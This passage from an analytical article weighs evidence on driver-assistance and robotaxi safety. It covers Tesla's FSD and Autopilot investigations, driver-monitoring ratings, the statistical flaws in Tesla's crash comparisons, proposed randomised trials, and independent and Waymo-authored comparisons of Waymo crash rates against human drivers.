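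NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. Its first tests of updated cars had raised doubts, and by May it knew of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Electrek reported in May 2026 that the second investigation was still open.

Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, since even a very good one would not have prevented every crash among two million cars. NHTSA needs to know the crash rate per Autopilot mile before and after the update, and whether the later crashes still involved drivers who had stopped watching. But Mueller and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt that more prominent alerts are enough. Autopilot already had escalating alerts and a lockout at the time, and over months of driving the volunteers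 learned to respond just soon enough.

### Force on the wheel and cameras on the eyes

A steering-wheel sensor detects whether something is turning the wheel slightly. It works in the dark and costs little, but it doesn't detect where the driver is looking. It can also miss a hand on the wheel. In about half of the initial reminders that Mueller and colleagues could assess, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. And a small force is enough to register, whether or not the person applying it is paying attention.

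A camera comes much closer to measuring attention, because it follows the driver's head and eyes. It can warn a driver who is looking down with both hands on the wheel, without warning one who is paying attention. Sunglasses, darkness or anything that blocks the lens can make it less reliable. It can also mistake looking at another object for looking at the road, as Ford's system probably did in the fatal Philadelphia crash of 2024. Even a driver who is looking straight ahead may be thinking about something else.

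IIHS tested both methods in its first safeguard ratings. Engineers blocked the camera, covered the driver's face, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free systems, held a foam block the size of a phone. To be rated good, a system had to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds, and add a third kind or begin an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds. If the driver still did nothing, it had to start slowing the car within 35 seconds. IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Some of the category scores from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* are below.

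| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Tesla FSD (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

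The overall rating also covers other features, such as whether the system works with the seat belt undone or automatic emergency braking off. IIHS tested Tesla software from before the December 2023 recall, so the scores do not apply to Tesla's current monitoring.

Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring of the 14 systems that IIHS tested. Yet BlueCruise classified both drivers as attentive in the fatal crashes of early 2024, which involved the same model that IIHS had tested. The tests covered long, obvious lapses in attention, but not the repeated short glances that kept resetting the timer in San Antonio.

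Carmakers can also give the driver more to do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators could control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. This seems sensible, although a driver who steers occasionally is not necessarily looking for hazards.

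### Two imperfect drivers

Defenders of driver assistance can accept most of this evidence and still argue that a car and a distracted person may drive better together than the person alone. Suppose a person driving by hand misses one hazard in 10,000, and an assistance system misses one in 1,000. The system is ten times worse and should not drive alone. But if the person catches nine out of ten of its failures, the two together will miss one hazard in 10,000, the same as the person alone. If the person catches 99 out of 100, they will miss one in 100,000. A supervisor can therefore be much less reliable than an ordinary driver and still improve safety.

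The car may also catch hazards that the driver misses. One participant in Mukherjee and colleagues' study described a cyclist that the car had detected first, and another said the car had swerved away from a vehicle running a red light. Such accounts are hard to check because nobody knows what the driver would have done. Automatic emergency braking can provide some of the same protection without taking over the steering, so the driver has no reason to stop watching.

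Tesla makes a version of this argument in its case for European approval. Tesla's *Article 39* describes a driver monitor that uses a camera and the steering wheel, escalates its warnings and finally stops the car. In North America, Tesla analysed 513 million lane changes by FSD and found that the monitor had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them. Tesla also recorded 67% fewer signs of fatigue on highways with FSD than in manual driving with active safety features. In European tests, more than 90% of Tesla's engineering drivers made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a mirror, before the car crossed the lane line.

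The main weakness of the 2.5% figure is that it relies on Tesla's own monitor. If the camera mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, supervision looks more effective than it is. Even if the figure is accurate, it represents nearly 13 million lane changes soon after a warning. The fatigue result is more surprising, since one would expect supervising to be tiring. It may be real, as people say that long drives are less draining with FSD. But Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for time of day or traffic, and drivers might use FSD more in daytime, when they are less sleepy. The European drivers were working for Tesla, so they are a poor guide to how customers behave after a year.

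Tesla also asked European regulators to let FSD start manoeuvres, such as lane changes, even when the monitor had detected that the driver was inattentive. Tesla may have a good reason, since missing a necessary lane change can also be dangerous, but the software would sometimes begin a manoeuvre despite evidence that nobody was checking it. Musk went further in November 2025, when he told shareholders that Tesla would soon let drivers text while using FSD, which would make it harder for them to supervise the car. Electrek reported six months later that Tesla had not allowed this.

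Still, the best safeguards are much stricter than those in the older studies. Lexus Teammate began its alerts four seconds after the test driver looked away and started to slow the car after 16. Owners seem willing to accept this. Most people in an IIHS survey who had received attention reminders found them helpful and felt safer because of them, according to Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*. The case for supervision would be much stronger if every carmaker combined fast alerts, lockouts and a camera that tracks repeated short glances.

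### An experiment on supervision

Researchers don't know what share of mistakes drivers fail to correct, or how that share changes as mistakes become rarer. They could measure this by staging harmless mistakes. For example, the car might start to drift towards an empty lane, then correct itself if the driver did nothing for two seconds. Researchers would randomly assign people to see such a mistake either every 1,000 miles or every 10,000. The car's real mistakes would have to be rarer than the staged ones.

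With 5,000 staged mistakes in each group, the figures in the supervision sum imply about five misses in the first group and 100 in the second. Fifty misses in the second group would mean that drivers' inattention exactly cancelled the improvement in the car. A much lower count would support Tesla, and a much higher one would support the safety researchers.

The second group would have to drive 50 million miles, about what 3,700 average American drivers cover in a year. That is far beyond a university's budget. But Tesla reports that its newer cars drove about 1.9 billion miles on FSD in North America in 2025, so they cover 50 million miles in roughly ten days. The experiment would still have to last at least a year, because drivers need time to form habits. Tesla could also give a randomly chosen half of each group a stricter monitor to find out how much monitoring reduces the misses.

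Staging mistakes on public roads would need regulators' permission and the drivers' consent, and drivers who expect a test may watch more carefully. Bainbridge also warned that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system, though some distrust might be useful in a car. If occasional staged mistakes kept drivers alert without leading them to switch the system off, carmakers could keep staging mistakes after the experiment ended.

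## Whether supervised driving crashes less than ordinary driving

Crash rates cover the car and its driver together, so they can show whether the pair is safe even without data on how many of the car's mistakes drivers fail to correct. Tesla has by far the most data, and it claims that people using FSD (Supervised) drive about seven times as far between serious crashes as the average American.

### Tesla's claim

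Tesla reported in November 2025 that drivers using FSD covered about 5.1 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor one, according to The Verge. Tesla put the US averages at 699,000 and 229,000 miles. By February 2026, Tesla had counted 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion North American miles, or one every 5.3 million, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

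Tesla classifies a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, and as minor if it doesn't but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The cars report both kinds automatically, and Tesla counts them regardless of who was to blame. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

Tesla's executives claimed that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. That figure combined FSD with Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Reuters reported that Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025.

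Tesla also publishes crash rates for Teslas that people drive by hand. In the notes to its safety report, it calls measuring FSD against these cars the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" because all the cars belong to the same fleet and record crashes in the same way. The most detailed version of this comparison, in evidence Tesla prepared for European regulators, covers North America from January to October 2025. The FSD figures come only from cars with the newer AI4 computer, and the hand-driven cars all have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

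| Type of road | Share of hand-driven miles | Share of FSD miles | Major collisions per million miles, by hand | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Main roads for through traffic | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 | 69% |
| Busier town streets | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 | 50% |
| Local streets | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 40% |

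Teslas on FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, or one every 5.0 million miles. Hand-driven Teslas had 12,668 in 25 billion miles, or one every 2.0 million. The difference is too large to be chance on each of the four types of road. But by this measure FSD drivers go two and a half times as far between major collisions, not seven times. Hand-driven Teslas already have the rest of the seven-fold advantage.

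### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla calculates the US average from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow truck. Many of those crashes don't set off an airbag. A car with only a dented bumper may count towards the average if the other car needed a tow.

The same federal data record which crashes set off airbags. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, used them to redo the comparison for Reuters, which reduced the claimed ten-fold advantage to about three-fold. Two other researchers checked his calculation. Benedetti doesn't think FSD is three times safer, because Tesla's method has other faults.

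The sevenfold claim has the same fault. If the correction is again a factor of three, the average American vehicle has an airbag crash about every 2.1 million miles.

| Group | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| US average for tow-away crashes, as Tesla calculates it | 0.7 million |
| US average for airbag crashes, using Benedetti's correction | About 2.1 million |
| Early Teslas without active safety features, driven by hand | 0.85 million |
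| Teslas with active safety features, driven by hand | 2.0 million |
| Teslas on FSD | 5.0 million |

On these figures, a modern Tesla driven by hand is no safer than the average American vehicle. That would be surprising, because Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and the whole US fleet is 12.8 years old. Newer cars of every make have better safety equipment, so Teslas ought to do well even if FSD did nothing. (The engineer Philip Koopman told Reuters that Tesla was in effect boasting that its jet was faster than a bomber from the Second World War.)

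One explanation is that the two counts still cover different crashes. Teslas report airbag crashes automatically, but the federal sample includes only crashes that the police know about. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and including those would raise the crash rate for the average American vehicle. The other possibility is that Teslas are ordinary in this respect. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Teslas have unimpressive insurance records for injury claims.

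Tesla's claim about minor collisions adds very little, because Tesla did not measure the US average for them. Hand-driven Teslas have about three minor collisions for every major one, and Tesla assumed the same ratio for everyone else to estimate a US average of 229,000 miles per minor collision. It also used the pattern in its own cars to split the US average between highways and other roads.

Tesla also says that FSD could save more than 32,000 American lives a year, roughly four-fifths of all US road deaths. Some researchers told Reuters that this figure was meaningless. It assumes that Teslas on FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including motorcycles and freight lorries, and are at least seven times safer than the vehicles they replace.

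### A better score without better driving

Even a comparison between Teslas can mislead, because people choose when to use FSD. Suppose everyone has one crash per million miles on highways and four in cities, whether or not an assistance system is on. If people use the system for highways 90% of the time, its crash rate will be:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 per million miles

Drivers who spend 40% of their miles on highways and steer for themselves will have a rate of:

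0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 per million miles

The system seems to cut crashes by more than half, although it makes no difference on either kind of road. Statisticians call this confounding.

Tesla's table can be used to remove at least part of this effect. If people used FSD on the same mix of roads as they drive by hand, and its crash rate on each type of road stayed the same, they would have a major collision every 3.8 million miles instead of every 5.0 million. The advantage over hand-driven Teslas would fall from 2.5 times to 1.9 times. Koopman got a similar figure, 1.8, for highways alone, using Tesla's November data.

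Roads of the same type still include both easy and hard miles. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the number of difficult manoeuvres. Suppose a hard mile on a town street is four times as dangerous as an easy one. If 40% of hand-driven miles are hard but only 10% of FSD miles are, the hand-driven crash rate will be 1.7 times the FSD rate even if FSD makes driving no safer. That difference would account for most of FSD's remaining advantage.

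Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the imbalance is that large. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic, and FSD can switch off in sun glare, leaving the driver to take over when driving is more dangerous. But some people may switch FSD on because they are tired or have been drinking, which would make FSD look worse than it is.

The cars and drivers differ too. Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with its newer computer but seems not to have done so for the hand-driven group, which therefore includes much older Teslas. People who pay for FSD may be older or more careful than other Tesla drivers, or live in places with better roads.

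Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies Autopilot crashes, had found the same problem in Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures. After he adjusted them for road type and drivers' ages, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. He told The Verge that FSD seemed to perform fairly well "on the surface" but that he had little confidence in the numbers because Tesla had misled people before.

One of Koopman's objections is weak. He finds it suspicious that Tesla's baseline shows crashes about three times as common off the highway as on it, when NHTSA's figures show a higher death rate on rural roads than on urban ones. Both could be true, because rural roads are not the same as highways and rural crashes are more often fatal.

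### Whether FSD is getting safer

Comparing FSD with itself a year earlier avoids some of these problems. Away from highways, major collisions fell 41%, from 0.58 per million FSD miles in 2024 to 0.34 in 2025, while the rates for hand-driven Teslas with active safety features changed much less. Tesla had released a major new version of the software at the end of 2024.

This is fairly good evidence against the fear that better software makes the driver and software together less safe. If drivers had relaxed faster than the software improved, the crash rate would have risen. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a different group of people may have been using FSD by 2025. But they were using it for a larger share of their town driving, which should have raised the rate, if anything.

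The fear may still be justified on highways, where drivers have the least to do. The rate there rose by 17%, from 0.101 to 0.118 collisions per million miles. The increase could easily be chance, because the 2024 figure comes from only 29 collisions.

Tesla reports two other results that are less impressive than they sound. Its engineers drove more than 793,000 miles on FSD in Europe without a collision that Tesla blamed on the software. At the North American rate for manually driven Teslas, an ordinary driver would have about a two-in-three chance of covering that distance without a major collision. Automatic emergency braking also activated 74–84% less often on FSD than in manual driving. But FSD can brake hard before the emergency system needs to act, so close calls may not have fallen by as much.

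### Five seconds and lost data

Federal rules require firms to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact, but Tesla's safety figures count only crashes where it was on within five seconds. Drivers sometimes need more than five seconds to deal with an unexpected danger. If FSD steers into the wrong lane and the driver takes over to correct it but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla will record a crash in manual driving.

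A 30-second window also has a drawback, because a car at 65 mph travels nearly 900 metres in that time. The longer window will therefore count drivers who left the highway, took the wheel and then hit somebody at a traffic light. Tesla could publish both counts. If the longer window added 100 major collisions to the 382, FSD's advantage on the same mix of roads would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5.

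Tesla also misses crashes that destroy the car's transmitter before it can report them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. These omissions matter a great deal when Tesla compares its cars with the US average, because federal statistics don't depend on a working transmitter. They matter less when Tesla compares FSD with manual driving, since a manually driven Tesla can lose its transmitter too. The missing crashes are still likely to be the worst, and Tesla publishes no separate count of deaths.

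### What the labellers saw

Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and 10 of them called the statistics misleading marketing. Seven of the nine former labellers Reuters interviewed said they would not trust FSD to drive them.

They described cars that did not pull over for emergency vehicles or brake on highway exits, one that hit a concrete wall, and others that hit animals without slowing down. Five former employees said that specific teams worked on the software's trouble with school buses. Reuters did not see the videos, so these accounts depend on the employees' memories.

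The labellers' distrust of FSD is weak evidence of how often it fails. Tesla's triggers select clips in which something may have gone wrong, so labellers mostly see failures and don't know how many uneventful miles were driven between clips.

But selection doesn't explain everything they said. Five employees said that speeding was common in the clips and that engineers treated it as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". If these accounts are true, Tesla tolerated speeding, however rare it was.

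A team in Palo Alto reviewed near misses with pedestrians. One employee said colleagues called it the "trauma team". Two people remembered clips in which the driver took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised someone at a crossing. Such a drive counts as a success in crash statistics, which is fair for a supervised car because the driver is part of the system. But the resulting crash rate doesn't show how often FSD would crash without a driver.

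### Insurers' evidence and automatic braking

Researchers who work with insurers need not rely on carmakers' figures. They compare cars of the same model with and without a feature and count all their crashes, whether or not the feature was on. An IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models, which the NTSB cited, found no benefit from partial automation beyond that of crash-avoidance features. According to Koopman, IIHS regards systems like FSD as conveniences, not safety features.

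Studies of this kind can detect a large benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2017 that cars with both a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had about half as many police-reported crashes in which they rear-ended another car. Automatic braking is normally on for the whole trip, so the result doesn't depend on whether drivers choose to use it on easy roads.

Partial automation could reduce crashes even though studies haven't detected a benefit. If owners used a system for 10% of their miles and it halved their crashes in those miles, their total would fall by only 5%, which a study could easily miss. The results for Nissan and BMW are also weak evidence about FSD, which works on city streets and has improved quickly. A comparable study of recent Teslas would be more useful than any of Tesla's own comparisons, but insurers would need to know which owners had FSD, and they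 can't identify subscribers from the car's model.

GM's figures are no better as evidence. Koopman cites the company's claim that Super Cruise had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles. That claim leaves out crashes in which someone else was at fault, an omission that would make most drivers' records look better too.

### Fatal crashes in redacted reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 is the main source of information about individual crashes. Firms must report whether an automated system was on, and they describe what happened. But the order doesn't require them to report mileage or fleet size, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. The reports also omit incidents without a crash, such as a car passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects.

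Tesla asks NHTSA to keep much of its information confidential. In a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal state that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes. They asked why NHTSA allows this, since its chief counsel can decide whether such information is confidential. They also wanted firms to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions.

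Journalists have had to work out for themselves which reports describe which deaths, as with the two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025. Popa reports that Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and the field for the system's operating area in both filings.

*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched another report to a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three deaths to the list. These reports don't always make clear whether the system was Autopilot or FSD, so it is hard to judge Tesla's current software from them.

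Even when a system was on, it may not have caused the crash. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). If Tesla published its crash narratives, outsiders could separate such cases from those in which the software ran a stop sign. Redacting them may sometimes hurt Tesla, because people can assume the software was at fault when it wasn't.

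NHTSA has a separate inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting, Electrek notes. Until it ends, even the number of reports is uncertain.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD. It covers all Teslas in the United States that have had the system, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody.

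Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla ran a red light. In some cases, the car stopped and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable, and Tesla has since taken action there. In other incidents, cars crossed double yellow lines, turned towards oncoming traffic or went straight on from a turn-only lane.

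NHTSA wants to know whether a driver could have prevented these violations. A driver waiting at a red light has little reason to expect the car to move, and by the time they brake it may already be in the intersection. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning before it acted. If the car moves too suddenly for anyone to respond, strict driver monitoring won't help.

Most red-light violations never lead to a complaint, so the investigation can't show whether FSD runs red lights more often than people do. It can still identify a particular defect in the software, and NHTSA can order a recall for an unreasonable risk even if the overall crash rate is low.

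By December 2025, NHTSA had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to search its own records for more. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and NHTSA extended the deadline for most of the answers to 23 February. Tesla also said it could prepare full details of only about ten incidents a week. If one record in 20 were relevant, preparing those details would take more than 40 weeks.

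The investigation was still active in May 2026. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, but it has not announced upgrading or closing this one.

### Choosing owners by lot

NHTSA has requested some of the data needed to settle whether supervised driving has fewer crashes than ordinary driving, including the miles that cars with FSD drove each month with the system on and off. Tesla would also have to divide those miles by road, weather and time of day, count crashes using both the five-second and 30-second windows, and report deaths. The most useful comparison would be between the same drivers in the same cars with FSD on and off. That would remove the differences between owners, though drivers would still choose when to switch the system on.

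A randomised trial would remove the need to account for which miles were easy or how long before a crash the driver took over. Tesla already gives some owners free trials of FSD. It could give a free year to a randomly chosen half of the owners who don't subscribe, then count every crash in both groups, whatever system was on at the time.

Tesla's American cars average about 10,000 miles a year. With 120,000 cars in each group, the owners without FSD would have about 600 major collisions in a year. If the owners with FSD used it for 30% of their miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, they would have about 510. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 trials. A much smaller gap would mean that FSD's apparent advantage came mostly from easy miles and careful owners, or that people given FSD rarely used it.

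The trial would be too small to compare deaths, since each group would have only about 15 at the average American rate. But Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States, so it could make the groups several times larger.

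## Whether driverless cars crash less than people

The main problem with Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised) is that people choose which miles the system drives. Robotaxi crash rates avoid this problem because a robotaxi has no driver who can switch the system off when the road gets difficult. Researchers still have to find a human crash rate that makes a fair comparison.

### Building a human benchmark

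The mix of roads can also distort this comparison, so a human benchmark should cover the same places where the robotaxis drive. Suppose people have two crashes per million miles in a city's quiet districts and eight in its busy ones, and do 80% of their driving in the quiet ones. Their overall rate is 3.2 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that is just as safe in each district, but does 80% of its driving in the busy ones, has a rate of 6.8 and looks more than twice as dangerous. Researchers also leave freeways out of the human figures, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them until after 2024.

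The comparison must also count the same kinds of crashes for robotaxis and human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules required robotaxi firms to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. People rarely call the police about such contacts. Researchers can remove trivial contacts from the robotaxi data or add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human data. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 in the police data represent 100 actual crashes. Adjusting for this raises the human injury crash rate by 47%.

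Comparisons can also mislead when they count crashes for human drivers but vehicles in crashes for robotaxis. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. A robotaxi firm counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make a robotaxi that is as safe as the average driver look 1.8 times as dangerous.

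### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The most careful independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at IIHS. It starts with every report that firms filed on Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024, and excludes those with no human equivalent.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
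| Real crashes on public roads with the system on | 736 |
| Crashes a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Waymo crashes with no driver in the car | 64 |

In the fourth step, which took most of the work, the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed. They didn't count one just because the car needed a tow truck, since a light knock to a sensor can leave a robotaxi unable to drive itself. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

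Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over almost exactly 50 million driverless miles in this period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's distance, so Waymo had 68% fewer.

The result is unlikely to be luck. A count of 64 typically varies by about its square root, or eight, through chance alone. Twice that in either direction gives a range of 48 to 80 crashes, or 0.96 to 1.60 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues calculated a more exact interval for the reduction, between 60% and 75%.

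The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but they included doubtful crashes in Waymo's total. They were sure about only 25 of the 64 crashes they counted and marked the other 39 "maybe". Without those 39, Waymo would have had 88% fewer crashes than people. The researchers may also have excluded too many crashes, since they left out another 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. Police were involved in 16% of the incidents they excluded across all firms. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, the total would rise to about 113, which is still 44% below the human rate. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 Waymo crashes.

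| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure is based on too few crashes to show whether Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo had two crashes there, and average drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's crash rate in Austin runs from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

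With 25 crashes in San Francisco, the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%. But the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, so the benchmark is probably too low for the streets where Waymo drove.

### Who hits whom

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on only 13 crashes, so it could be due to chance. People often complain that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other drivers to run into them, but if this were a serious problem, Waymo's cars would probably be hit from behind more often than other cars.

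*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared types of crashes instead of rates, so it could include firms that don't publish their mileage. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions of 2,450 incidents. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Driverless cars also had a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, and of crashes while turning across oncoming traffic. A firm's cars could have this mix of crashes and still crash more often than people, so Jang's results support the IIHS study but can't replace it.

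Other companies' robotaxis are not necessarily as safe as Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, counted even minor contacts as crashes. Waymo's driverless pilot had 14.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 for people driving for Uber. Cruise, which lost its permit after a crash in October 2023, had about 60.

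### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than average drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Waymo's researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in papers that covered 7.1 million miles and later 56.7 million. Anyone can download the crash list and the mileage and repeat the calculation.

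Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own percentage, but the underlying crash rates are very different. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while IIHS counts 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo includes injuries that nobody would have reported to the police, and it corrects the human rate for unreported crashes. It also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

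| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, IIHS | The same, Waymo | Waymo's figure without the correction for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

Without the correction, the benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high, presumably because of where its cars drive. The higher benchmark explains why San Francisco is Waymo's weakest large city in the IIHS study but its best in the company's own data, with 90% fewer injury crashes.

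Waymo's choice is reasonable because central San Francisco is much harder to drive in than the suburbs, but it has a large effect on the results. With IIHS's benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 64% instead of 90% in San Francisco, and about 69% instead of 82% across all cities. The exact percentage is uncertain, but Waymo's cars are less dangerous than the average driver under any plausible benchmark.

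### Authorship, empty cars and a low bar

Waymo's staff wrote the papers on Waymo's safety, and even the IIHS study isn't entirely independent of the company. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees, and they relied on Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions. Such descriptions can influence how a crash is interpreted. In 26 crashes, the damage suggested that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but Jang's language model classified only seven that way, apparently because it relied on the firm's account.

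This casts more doubt on who caused each crash than on how many there were. A federal order requires Waymo to report crashes, and hiding one that injured somebody would be risky because the other driver, the police and the insurer would all know about it. Insurance claims provide a separate check, since the people making them have no reason to protect Waymo. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re and co-written by Waymo staff. It found that Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

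Empty cars are a more serious problem. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, which empty cars can't explain because a Waymo car's airbags go off whether or not it has passengers.

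Robotaxis can also crash while driving without passengers. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) quotes the transport researcher David Zipper, who argued that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than the same trip with a human driver. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the cars drive two miles in total for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per passenger mile. The second figure is fairer for someone who would otherwise drive their own car. For someone who would otherwise take a human-driven taxi, a fair comparison also counts that taxi's empty miles.

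Some critics think the average driver is the wrong standard. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unlivable. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, and a sober, attentive driver is much safer. Nobody can calculate how much safer, because there is no record of how many miles people drive in each of these conditions. The average is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's driving with Waymo's would prevent injuries, but it's a poor guide to how safe a robotaxi could be.

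Weather and road type also limit the evidence. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on a wet road, and Waymo's main cities get little snow. Waymo compares its cars with people only on surface streets because it has too few freeway miles, so its crash figures are not evidence that its cars are safe on freeways.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes a long time to produce useful evidence. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N miles without a death, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below:

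3 ÷ N

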